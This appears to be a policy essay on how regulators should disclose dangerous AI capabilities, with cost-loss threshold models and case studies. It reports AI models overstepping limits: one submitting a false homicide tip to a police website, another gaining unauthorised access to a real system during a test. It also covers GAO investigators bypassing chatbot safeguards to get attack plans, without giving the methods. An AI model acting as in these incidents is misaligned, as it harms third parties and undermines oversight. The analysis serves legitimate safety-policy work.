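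Willis argues that these notices won't help attackers because they contain no technical details and because everyone already assumes that complex software has flaws. That is convincing for a product as large as Windows, but less so for a small component such as libgav1, a video decoder, because an attacker with a capable AI model could search all of its code. Willis treated the policy as a trial and promised to monitor its effects.

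The notices also show how well manufacturers meet a deadline. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists 63 flaws reported in 2026 that, by 3 November, manufacturers had either fixed or left unfixed past its 90-day deadline. They fixed 54 on time and three late, and had not yet fixed the other six. Half of the fixes took 42 days or less. Manufacturers fixed only 29 of the 63 within 45 days, the deadline CERT/CC uses, although some might have worked faster if given less time. The figures slightly overstate manufacturers' speed, because they include quick fixes to recent reports but leave out 44 reports that were still open and not yet due.

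Five of the six overdue flaws were in Google's own Pixel phones and Android software. This partly answers Ian McKellar's objection, in a reader comment on Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), that Google benefits from reducing confidence in its competitors' products. An AI regulator, which has no rival product to sell, could borrow the idea by publishing the dates a jailbreak was reported and fixed, once the developer has blocked it. This would show customers how quickly the developer responds without revealing the method to misusers.

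### What attackers do with published flaws

Attacks on a software flaw usually increase greatly after it is published. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) searched records of files from 11 million computers for malicious files that had exploited a flaw before it became public. They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which had not previously been linked to attacks before disclosure. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure (The Register, 2012). After disclosure, the volume of attacks on a flaw grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

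Both sides of the disclosure debate can cite these results. Attackers had exploited the flaws for most of a year while nobody could defend against them, so secrecy had not kept people safe. But the early attacks mostly hit a small number of computers, and publication brought in other attackers. The study counts attempted attacks, and some of the later ones will have failed because the owner had installed a fix. It also covers only flaws that attackers had already found, so we can't infer from it what would have happened if researchers had kept quiet about a flaw that no attacker knew about.

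Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, used alerts from companies' intrusion-detection systems to compare security flaws that researchers published immediately and in full with flaws they first reported privately. Immediate disclosure made a first attack more likely, and attacks then spread faster and reached more of the companies. The total number of attacks did not change, but more of them came early, when fewer companies had protected themselves. The effect was larger when researchers were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overworked security staff.

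Publication puts pressure on manufacturers. In a 2010 study of flaws from the early 2000s, Ashish Arora and colleagues found that a manufacturer that had not yet released a fix was about two and a half times as likely to do so on any given day once the flaw was public. If the daily chance rose from 1% to 2.5%, for example, the average wait would fall from 100 days to 40. Which flaws became public was not random, so part of the difference may have another cause.

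Suppose a secret flaw attracts 10 attacks a day and takes 100 days to fix, for a total of 1,000 attacks. If publication cuts the wait to 40 days but raises the rate to 100 attacks a day, the total will be 4,000. Publishing an unfixed flaw reduces the number of attacks before the fix only if it shortens the wait by a larger factor than it increases the daily rate. In this example, the rate would have to stay below 25 attacks a day, two and a half times the original, and Bilge and Dumitras usually found much larger increases.

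So the deadline helps mostly by giving the manufacturer a reason to fix the flaw before it passes. It only works if the manufacturer believes it, so researchers must sometimes publish flaws that nobody has fixed. Even then, some users can protect themselves by switching off the affected feature, a benefit the calculation doesn't include.

### How AI shortens the delay

The time between publication and attack was shrinking before AI could do much of the work of exploiting flaws. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a flaw in 2018 and 2019, but five days in 2023. In January 2026 another security company, VulnCheck, reported that about 29% of the flaws it first identified as exploited in 2025 came under attack on or before the day of publication, up from about 24% a year earlier. VulnCheck's figures include attacks that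 began before publication, so publication can't have caused all of them. Neither company's figures isolate the effect of AI.

More direct evidence that AI can do the technical work quickly came in August 2025. The researchers Efi Weiss and Nahman Khayet showed that an AI system they had built could turn descriptions of published flaws into working attack code in about 15 minutes, for about a dollar each. Models have since become much better at hacking. A manufacturer that says nothing about a flaw can still reveal it by releasing a fix, as Google's November 2026 warning about attackers and patches suggests.

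AI models weaken the usual compromise of publishing a general description and leaving out the specifics. In 2012 a skilled person might have needed weeks to work out the missing details, but a capable model may now need only minutes. Withholding details for 30 days gives users ample time to install a fix if attackers need that long to work them out. If attackers need only an afternoon, the wait mainly delays information that defenders could use to detect attacks.

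A quiet fix to a hosted AI model reveals less to attackers than a software patch does. When the developer adds a filter, it stays on the developer's computers, so attackers can't compare the old version with the new one line by line. They can only send questions and see which ones the model now refuses. But anyone can compare the corrected version of an open-weight model with the original, and the original will still work.

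### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, modified bird flu viruses so that they could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. The scientists wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so. They sent their results to *Science* and *Nature*.

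The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to read the papers. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. It also wanted the government to find a way to give the full version to scientists and health officials who needed it. In January 2012 the researchers announced a voluntary pause in this kind of work, which lasted about a year.

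Redaction was hard to organise. Health agencies in countries with bird flu outbreaks wanted to know which mutations to look for, but the board wanted to remove much of that information. Nobody had a system for deciding which flu scientists could see the full papers, or for stopping them from passing the information on. American officials also found that freedom-of-information and export-control laws made selective sharing difficult. In February, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva concluded that a redacted version would not be practical and favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay.

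The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions of both papers. Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died, so the result was less frightening than early news reports had suggested. The board also heard new evidence that the details could help with surveillance. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to six for Fouchier's. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained that the organisers had arranged the meeting to produce that result. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

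No one is known to have used either paper to cause harm. That is only weak evidence that publication was safe, because few people had the skill to use them and anyone planning to misuse them might wait years. The board's first recommendation depended on a secure way to share the details, and none existed. A regulator that plans to publish a short notice and share the rest with trusted readers should set up a secure channel first. Fouchier had already outlined the results at a scientific conference in September, so the idea was public whatever the board decided.

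### What the GAO published about chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had to make similar choices for its covert tests of AI platforms. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814), investigators tested the four most used platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in spring 2026. They randomly assigned each platform either a bombing scenario meant to cause mass casualties or an electricity grid attack scenario meant to cause economic damage. The safeguards on all four platforms responded, for example by refusing to answer or suspending an account, but the investigators bypassed them.

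*Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports on attack plans that a watchdog obtained from four AI platforms. Two planned vehicle bombings, and the other two planned attacks on electricity substations, one with a drone and one with firearms. Each plan took less than 12 hours to produce. The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews, including one with a bomb squad commander. They found some mistakes, such as roads in the wrong place, but judged the plans viable.

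GAO named the four platforms but labeled their results A to D, without saying which letter stood for which platform. Naming the platforms did little to help misusers choose a chatbot, because these were the four that most people already used. It did show lawmakers that the problem went beyond one careless company, and it led each developer to reply in writing.

Labeling the platforms with letters gave less protection against misuse than it appears to. Two of the four had produced plans for a bombing, so someone who picked a platform at random would have had an even chance of choosing one of those two, and could easily have tried all four. The letters mainly prevented an unfair comparison. *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (ABC News, 2026) reports that GAO tested each platform once, on one scenario. If GAO had matched names to results, newspapers could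 have reported that one company's chatbot plans bombings and another's plans drone attacks, although the difference came from a random draw.

**Kinds of attack.** Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) notes that the public summary gives the targets of the two bombing plans as a hotel and a convention centre but does not name the buildings. That level of detail seems about right. Security managers and electricity companies learn what sort of attack to prepare for, and both kinds were already familiar from earlier plots. The owners of the buildings and substations that the chatbots picked have a stronger claim to know, but a private call would be enough.

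GAO wrote that the information in the plans was not new, and that the platforms had assembled it in hours "rather than weeks or months". This may be the most useful sentence in the summary because it shows what the platforms added. GAO was right to withhold the plans. If the platforms' contribution was to put scattered facts together, reprinting a finished plan would give readers the dangerous part, even though every fact in it was already public.

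The 12-hour figure is better supported than the comparison with weeks or months, which only a control group could confirm. One run per platform shows that a fast result is possible, but not how much time the chatbot usually saves or whether a novice could do as well as a trained investigator.

ABC News reports that GAO removed specific results and information about the models from the public report, and shared its findings with companies that asked for them. Withholding the methods did the public almost no harm, since a household can't do anything with them. But without the model versions, readers can't tell whether the results apply to the chatbot they use today. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. Developers will find it harder to fix a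 failure they can't reproduce, so GAO should have offered all four companies the full record without waiting for a request.

GAO issued the report on 16 October and released it to the public on 18 November, 33 days later. GAO routinely lets the member of Congress who requested a report hold it for up to 30 days before publication, so the delay was not necessarily a disclosure deadline. The report includes letters from the companies, so they had known about the findings for longer than 33 days. They told GAO that they had improved their safeguards since the spring.

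GAO could have made better use of the delay by repeating its tests. By November the results were about seven months old, and several of the companies had released new models. If the same requests had failed in October, the report could have said so, and readers would have been less alarmed. Google's reply about earlier models would not have been very convincing if the requests had still worked.

GAO wrote the report for Congress, and it gave ordinary people no precautions to take. It did influence its intended readers. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested it, promised that one of her first hearings as chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee in 2027 would be about AI risks. Lawmakers needed to know that safeguards on all four leading platforms had failed against government investigators, and GAO told them that without publishing anything an attacker could copy. The omissions mostly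 left readers unsure how serious the failure was or whether it had lasted.

### What redaction costs

The same problem is more serious when the redacted material is the main evidence for a conclusion. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic had given METR access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

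Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This is a real information hazard, since a technique that speeds up one laboratory could speed up its rivals. But a company would also have commercial reasons to keep such a technique secret, and readers of a redacted page can't tell which reason mattered more.

Readers therefore have to take METR's main finding largely on trust. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. To judge which assessment is right, an outside expert would need the evidence that Anthropic removed. METR did at least say that the material was missing and why, so readers know how much of the argument they can't check.

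A regulator faces the same choice over a dangerous capability, and has more power than METR to decide for itself. It should let the developer propose redactions, because the developer knows best what a rival or an attacker could use, but it should make the final decision. It should state in the notice what kind of evidence it removed, who asked for the removal, and when it will reconsider the removal. It could also ask an independent expert to read the full version and state publicly whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusion. This would have helped in the Fable 5 dispute, where Anthropic chose the outside reader.

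### Seven levels of detail

The list runs from least detail to most and uses the example of a chatbot that can help someone attack a regional water supply.

1. **A danger exists.** "Some AI systems can help people plan attacks on water supplies." Lawmakers need this to decide whether to act, and the public may reasonably want to know it. It gives an attacker no method, but it can still put the idea in someone's head.
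2. **Who is at risk and what they should do.** "Water companies should disconnect pump controllers from the internet this week." The potential targets need this most. When the target is the public, as with voice-cloning fraud, everyone does.
3. **How strong the evidence is.** This includes how often the method worked, how much skill it took, and whether other tools can do the same. A severity score can summarise some of it. Other developers, outside experts and lawmakers need these facts to challenge a mistaken finding. Most of them can be public, although a very high success rate also advertises the method.
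4. **Which product and which versions.** Customers need this if they can switch or update, and so do businesses that have built the model into their own products.
5. **Which safeguard failed, in general terms.** Other developers need this so that they can look for the same weakness in their own models. The public doesn't.
6. **What the system produced.** The people responsible for any target named in the plan need to see the relevant part, and a few specialists have to judge whether the plan would work. The regulator should not publish it, even if every fact in it is available elsewhere.
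7. **Steps that reproduce the result.** The developer needs these to repair the fault, and an independent tester needs them to confirm the finding and check the repair.

Publishing a little detail can be as dangerous as publishing a lot. The fourth level is only a name and a version number, but until the developer fixes the fault, a misuser may be able to use them to find everything in the sixth. For a hosted model, the regulator can usually publish the first three levels immediately and add the name after the fix.

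Software researchers often publish the steps for exploiting a flaw once the program's users have updated, because the steps are then of little use to attackers. But a jailbreak may also work on other companies' models, or on open-weight copies that the developer can't update. Before publishing the steps, a regulator would need to know that they fail on every widely used model. Even then, few readers other than developers and testers would have a use for them.

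## Telling some people before the public

The developer, the likely targets and the public need different details, so a regulator can also tell them at different times. In a staged warning, the regulator tells the developer first, then the people who can defend against the danger, and finally the public.

Suppose a laboratory confirms on a Monday that a chatbot will help someone plan an attack on the regional water supply. That afternoon the regulator sends the developer the requests that produced the plan. The developer adds a filter on Wednesday, but on Thursday the laboratory's testers get past it by rewording a request. The regulator then tells the water companies which equipment the plan targets, without explaining how to jailbreak the chatbot. The companies spend the next week disconnecting that equipment from the internet. Once the developer has added a second filter that the testers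 can't get past, the regulator publishes a short notice naming the chatbot.

The water companies lost three days because the regulator waited to see whether the first filter would work. If it had doubted the filter, it should have called them on Monday too. With an open-weight model there is no filter to wait for, so the regulator should tell the developer and the defenders at the same time.

### Two designs from 2024

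*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a permanent system for such warnings, based loosely on how software researchers report flaws. "Finders", such as developers and outside researchers, would send evidence of a dangerous capability to a clearinghouse in the US government, which would pass the important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to respond. Each type of risk would have a lead agency, so that no agency could assume another was dealing with it. The aim was to give defenders as much time as possible before the information became public.

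The proposal describes two hypothetical cases. In one, testers discover before release that a model is good at hacking, and the government and developers use it to strengthen critical infrastructure. In the other, someone improves an open-source tool for biological design until it gives real help with making pathogens, and governments then track progress in the field and gradually develop countermeasures. A head start of a few weeks could make a large difference in the hacking case but would achieve little in the biological one, because vaccines and other countermeasures take much longer to develop and anyone could download the tool in the meantime.

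Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed complained that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. A company that is unsure what counts might report everything to avoid liability, overwhelming the clearinghouse with trivial reports. Or it might report too little if it feared that the law would not protect some of its reports.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) focuses on what developers should report and to whom. Under its proposal, only the government would receive commercially sensitive details, such as how a company trains its next model. The government, other developers and independent experts would all receive test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and accounts of incidents and near misses. A developer would see other companies' reports only if it contributed its own.

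That rule gives companies a reason to take part, but it is a poor way to distribute an urgent warning. If a jailbreak also works on the model of a company that did not take part, that company's customers are in as much danger as anyone else's. Hospitals, banks and water companies are not among the recipients either, so an official would still have to tell them.

Governments have since built parts of these systems. In November 2024 the US formed a taskforce to test AI for national security risks, and NIST reports that more than ten agencies had joined by May 2026. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI let Britain's AISI test unreleased safeguards and models without guardrails, and Anthropic worked with American and British government researchers. Some state laws now require developers to report incidents. But President Trump revoked the federal reporting order that O'Brien and colleagues hoped to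 strengthen, and in 2026 CNAS was still proposing a standing federal process for jailbreak reports.

### From a closed meeting to a public warning

Without a clearinghouse, officials and companies largely improvised their warnings about AI hacking in 2026. The first was about Mythos Preview, an earlier version of the Anthropic model that the US government forced offline in June.

| Date | Warning | Audience | Requested action | Model named? |
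|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Closed meeting with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell | Heads of the largest US banks | Understand the risk and protect their systems | Yes, Mythos |
| The same week | Anthropic's limited release | About 40 companies, mostly in technology | Use the model to secure important systems before similar models spread | Yes, Mythos |
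| 22 June | Public statement by the Five Eyes cyber agencies | Business leaders | Take five precautions, including faster patching | No |
| 1 December | Public post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), with test results from AISI | All organisations | Reduce internet exposure, patch within hours and redo old risk assessments | Yes, two OpenAI models in AISI's results |

Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended the April meeting at the Treasury, but Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not. Regulators consider all the invited banks important to the stability of the financial system. Many of the executives were already in Washington, which made it easier to gather them at short notice.

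In Reuters's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (2026), a source said Anthropic had already briefed senior officials and important companies. Through Project Glasswing, it gave early access to Mythos to companies that included Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan. This was close to O'Brien's hacking case, except that a company rather than a government clearinghouse chose the defenders. Anthropic also publicly stated that Mythos could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser, so the general danger was public from the start even though access to the model remained restricted.

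The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In June, their cyber agencies warned that AI would transform hacking within months. Their statement, published by the NSA as *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), asked leaders to limit their systems' exposure to the internet, patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten access controls and rehearse for attacks. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026) called the statement light on details and mostly a restatement of standard advice.

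That advice contained nothing an attacker could use, so it did not need to wait 11 weeks after the bank meeting. By the time the advice appeared, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and the US government had forced it offline. Six agencies in five countries may have needed some of that time to agree on the wording. Businesses could already read AISI's April results, which showed that Mythos could complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, but a busy manager is more likely to miss a test report than an instruction from the national cyber agency.

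British officials moved faster in the autumn. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI released the model a few days later, and AISI published its results on 1 December, 18 days after finishing the tests. The fastest successful attack cost about $50 in computing.

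The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) the same day. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC's main instructions were to disconnect anything that does not need the internet, take old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them, and use passkeys or a second login check. The NCSC also said that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, and that similar hacking ability would probably reach open-weight models during 2027.

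It also cautioned against reading the test as proof that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. One reason was that no security team was watching the simulated network, and another was that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

### Leaks and private profit

News of the bank meeting reached the press on 9 April, two days after it took place. Secrets become much harder to keep as more people learn them. Suppose each person who knows about a danger has one chance in 1,000 of telling a journalist in any given week, independently of the others. If five people know, the chance of a leak within ten weeks is about 5%. If 40 companies each tell ten employees, 400 people know, and the chance is about 33% in the first week and 98% within ten. A regulator therefore can't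 tell that many people if it needs ten weeks of secrecy, and should expect to publish soon after telling them.

The April leak gave criminals little help, because Anthropic had already described what Mythos could do. But bank customers learned from it that senior officials were worried. Bloomberg and Reuters had to rely on unnamed sources, because the Federal Reserve declined to comment and the Treasury did not immediately respond. On Friday Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said on television that the government was taking every step it could to keep people safe. Officials could have prepared a short statement before the meeting to tell customers whether they needed to do anything.

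People who know about a danger early can also profit from it. In August 2016 the security company MedSec told an investment firm, Muddy Waters, instead of the manufacturer about flaws it had found in St. Jude Medical's heart devices. Muddy Waters bet against St. Jude's shares and published the allegations, and the shares fell about 5% that day. MedSec's payment depended on how well the bet did. In January 2017 the FDA confirmed that hackers could exploit flaws in a transmitter used with the devices, and St. Jude released a fix.

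Early warning of a dangerous AI capability could tempt recipients to trade on it. If a regulator tells a bank that a model can break into one company's software, the bank's traders could sell that company's shares before other shareholders find out. In American law, trading on private information is generally illegal only if it breaches a duty, such as a duty to keep the information confidential. The regulator should therefore get recipients to accept that duty in writing before it briefs them, and record who learned what and when. Government staff need the same rule. Several US senators sold shares after private briefings on the coronavirus in early 2020. The Justice Department charged none of them, but the sales damaged trust in the briefings.

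### Who hears late

A closed meeting favours organisations that officials already know. The banks at the Treasury had large security departments, while small banks, which might have needed more help, had to read about the meeting in the news. IHA's *Agencies issue joint statement on AI and increased cyber risk* shows an American hospital association passing on the Five Eyes warning in June. A hospital that relied on its association would have received that warning 11 weeks after the bank chiefs got theirs.

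Whether it is unfair to tell large companies first depends on what they do with the information. When Apple repairs a flaw in its phones, a rural clinic that uses them gets the repair too, whereas other banks gain much less when JPMorgan repairs its own network. A regulator that can tell only a few organisations should therefore start with the makers of widely used software, on condition that they release each fix to all their customers at once. Early access to a model like Mythos also gives a company a commercial advantage, because it can use the model to improve its products while competitors wait. The regulator can reduce that advantage by admitting competitors on the same terms or by limiting what participants may use the model for.

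Small organisations rarely need the technical finding. A hospital with one computer technician can do little with a 40-page analysis of an AI model, but could use a message from its software supplier that identifies the affected machine and explains how to isolate it. Suppliers and trade associations can reach thousands of such organisations without inviting any to a confidential briefing. Because so many people would receive the message, the regulator should assume it will become public and leave out anything that would help an attacker.

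Foreign governments also heard at different times. Canada's central bank met the country's main banks about Mythos on 10 April, the day after the American story broke, and Bloomberg cited a report that the Bank of England would hold a similar meeting. Both may have known earlier through private channels. Britain has its own testing institute, and the UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes its work on using frontier models to defend public systems. A country with no such institute or defensive work must depend on what the developer or a friendly government chooses to share. The American order of June made this harder by barring foreign nationals, including those working on defence, from using either of Anthropic's models.

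### When the private stage has no end

Officials who plan to publish later may never do so. In October 2024, NIST supported a two-day exercise at a security conference in Virginia, where several dozen researchers attacked AI systems to find their weaknesses. The following August, WIRED reported that the researchers had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, for example by leaking personal data, and had also found gaps in the government's guidance on assessing AI risks. The participants wrote a report, but NIST did not publish it.

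People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the claim about the motive relies on unnamed sources. A participant confirmed in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the report never appeared and hinted that the change of government in January 2025 was the reason.

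Even if the developers in the exercise received the results, other companies could not use them to check their own products. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which describes a later exercise, shows that NIST can publish this kind of work. If a publication date had been agreed before the 2024 exercise, it might still have been cancelled after the change of government, but someone would have had to cancel it openly instead of simply not publishing the report.

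The delay in Philadelphia had a different cause. In July 2026 Anthropic was testing a model by having it interact with randomly selected websites, according to KYW Newsradio's *PPD receives false unsolved homicide report from Anthropic AI model* (2026). One was a police site for anonymous tips about unsolved murders, where the model submitted a false tip. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Lund, 2026) identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5. PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026) reports that the tip went to a spam folder, that Anthropic did not discover the submission until 28 September, and that the police called the delay in telling them "unacceptable".

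An Anthropic AI test submitted a fake homicide tip on the Philadelphia police website, on 18 July according to KYW Newsradio or 28 July according to PhillyVoice. Anthropic therefore didn't notice the tip for either 72 or 62 days. It told the police within 11 days of finding it, and they alerted the public on 9 October (O'Mara, 2026, *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website*). Most of the delay came from failing to notice the incident. If the tip had reached a detective, it might have wasted time or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

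Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the same day. Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved, but had left the organisations unnamed at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a reasonable use of private notice, and it left the Philadelphia police free to identify themselves.

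Another incident went unnoticed for seven months. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real computer system during a test that Anthropic believed had no internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the case. Staff found it in August while gathering records for METR, and the company published it on 9 September. A rule requiring developers to notify victims within three days of discovery would not have helped before August. Regulators also need to require developers to look for such incidents, and should ask when each one occurred and when it was discovered.

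### What a head start can achieve

Private notice is still often the right way to begin. It gives the developer a chance to correct a mistaken finding or block a jailbreak before the news spreads. Waiting a week to tell households does them little harm if they can do nothing about the danger.

Events after the Mythos warnings offer some support for giving defenders a head start. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers had issued patches at record rates after the Five Eyes statement, while nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Defenders may have used their early access well. But AI also finds more flaws to patch, and criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tools, so the figures can't show how many attacks the early notice prevented.

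By November, the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers exploited no new weaknesses and mostly relied on widely available hacking software combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to hosted ones.

Keeping Mythos's discoveries secret could not have stopped attacks on old, familiar weaknesses. Organisations needed to install patches and disconnect unnecessary systems, and officials could have told everyone to do so in April. A regulator can publish such general precautions on the first day and keep the specific flaws private until someone has fixed them.

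### What should end the private stage

The private stage should end as soon as any one of four events happens, and the regulator should write these events down at the start.

Once independent testers confirm that a fix holds against variations of the original method, the regulator can publish without giving misusers a working tool. For ordinary software, the regulator should first give customers some time to install the update, but a filter on a hosted model needs no such delay.

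When a journalist calls with the main facts from a leak, the regulator may have only a few hours before the story appears, so it should have a draft statement ready from the day it tells anyone outside its own staff. It should confirm what is true, correct what is false and tell people whether they need to act. It should not release the method just because the danger's existence has leaked.

The developer's logs or a victim's report may show that someone other than the testers is already misusing the capability. Secrecy then mainly keeps defenders from learning about the danger, so the regulator should warn the likely targets the same day. If police ask for a short delay to identify the attacker, the regulator could postpone the public notice, but only after warning the targets.

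Some dangers have no fix, never leak and leave no visible trace of misuse, so the regulator also needs a deadline for warning the public. Thirty days seems enough for a hosted model, since Anthropic trained and released a new filter for Fable 5 in less than three weeks. Two weeks may be enough for an open-weight model, because the regulator is waiting only for defenders to prepare, not for a fix. Both periods are shorter than is usual for software flaws and may prove too short.

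An official should be able to extend the deadline once, for a stated period, if publication would still expose people to serious harm. A named person should sign the extension and give the reasons to someone outside the agency, such as a legislative committee or an auditor with access to the full finding. When the extra time runs out, the regulator may still have to withhold the method, but it can publish that it found a danger, whom it told and when, and what those people have done about it.

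## Deciding whether and when to warn

Weather forecasters can work out how likely a storm must be to justify a warning by comparing the damage it would do with the cost of preparing for it. An AI regulator can make a similar calculation, but it must also count the misuse its warning might cause. In some cases the required probability is above 100%, which means the regulator should not publish the warning even if it is certain of the danger.

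### The cost-loss model

Suppose protecting against a danger costs C, whether or not the danger arrives, and people who don't protect themselves lose L if it does. If the probability of the danger is p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so protection is cheaper when p is greater than C/L. The students deciding whether to salt imaginary roads faced this choice, with a threshold of 20%.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the model to Aesop's fable. When the shepherd boy shouts, six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, for a total of $60. A wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, for a total of $600. The boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. As many as nine in ten of his alarms might then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped listening after two or three false ones.

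If false alarms make people less responsive, the best threshold for warning is higher. In the simplest version of Roulston and Smith's model, the share of people who respond equals the threshold, so if a forecaster warns at a 10% chance of severe weather, only 10% of people respond. When precautions are cheap, the best threshold is then about 58%, close to the 60% that the Met Office, Britain's weather service, was using for its early warnings of severe weather. But the tornado research supports a much smaller drop in response than the model assumes, so an AI regulator that copied the 60% threshold would fail to warn about many dangers that merit a warning.

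Doctors use the same reasoning. They may treat a patient for malaria even when it is not very likely, because the disease can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. Both examples come from *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*.

### Adding the harm a warning can do

The basic model assumes that protection always works and that the warning itself does no damage. For AI, the calculation needs six quantities.

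| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The probability that the danger is real |
| L | The harm to expect without a warning if the danger is real |
| r | The share of L that people prevent by acting on the warning |
| u | The extra misuse the warning causes, as a share of L |
| C | The cost of responding, including lost use of the product |
| F | The added cost of a false alarm, such as a weaker response to the next warning |

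Recall completion rates give a rough idea of r. Research on copycats and published software flaws is relevant to u, and the tornado studies are relevant to F.

If the danger is real, the warning prevents harm worth rL and causes harm worth uL. People pay C in either case, and if the danger is not real, the false alarm costs F as well. The average net value of a warning is therefore:

pL(r − u) − C − (1 − p)F

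The regulator should publish if this is above zero. Moving the terms without p to the other side gives p × (L(r − u) + F) > C + F, so the threshold probability is:

(C + F) / (L(r − u) + F)

This works only if r is greater than u. Otherwise the warning does at least as much harm as good even when the danger is real, so no probability of danger can justify it. If r is only slightly greater than u, the threshold may be above 1, in which case no probability can justify the warning either.

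When u and F are zero, the formula becomes C/(rL). *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives the same expression for a treatment that prevents only part of a disease's harm. It also warns against counting the same thing in both the probability and the outcome. Suppose analysts expect $80 million of harm if a jailbreak works as reported, and think there is a 50% chance (p) that it does. L is then $80 million. If they reduce L to $40 million because they doubt the report, and then multiply by p, they count their doubt twice. L should, however, allow for the chance that nobody misuses a capability that is real.

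### Three invented cases

The figures in these cases are invented. In each case, responding costs $2 million (C) and a false alarm costs another $1 million (F).

| Case | L | r | u | Net harm prevented if real, L(r − u) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model that the developer can fix in ten days | $40m | 5% | 4% | $0.4m | 2.14 |
| Voice-cloning fraud | $40m | 20% | 1% | $7.6m | 0.35 |
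| Open-weight model that helps with hacking | $400m | 5% | 2% | $12m | 0.23 |

For the hosted model, the threshold is 3 ÷ 1.4, or more than 200%, so the regulator should not publish a warning before the fix. Even if the regulator were certain of the danger, a public warning would prevent a net $0.4 million of harm and cost $2 million.

The regulator should still tell the developer, and by the same formula it needs little evidence to do so. Suppose the harm would continue at $4 million a day for 100 days if nobody told the developer, and that a private report leads to a fix after ten days. The report then prevents $360 million of the $400 million in harm. If checking the report costs the developer $0.2 million, a false report costs another $0.1 million, and nothing leaks, the regulator should report even if the probability that its finding is true is only one in 1,000.

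Families can protect themselves against voice-cloning fraud by agreeing on a password, and criminals already know about this kind of fraud. The regulator should publish a warning if it thinks the danger is more than about 35% likely.

Few people can do much about the open-weight model, and a public warning will attract some attackers. But the expected harm is ten times as large, and no fix can reach the copies people have downloaded, so a probability of 23% is enough to justify a warning. If the regulator has already told the main defenders privately, it should count only the remaining harm and the people who haven't yet heard.

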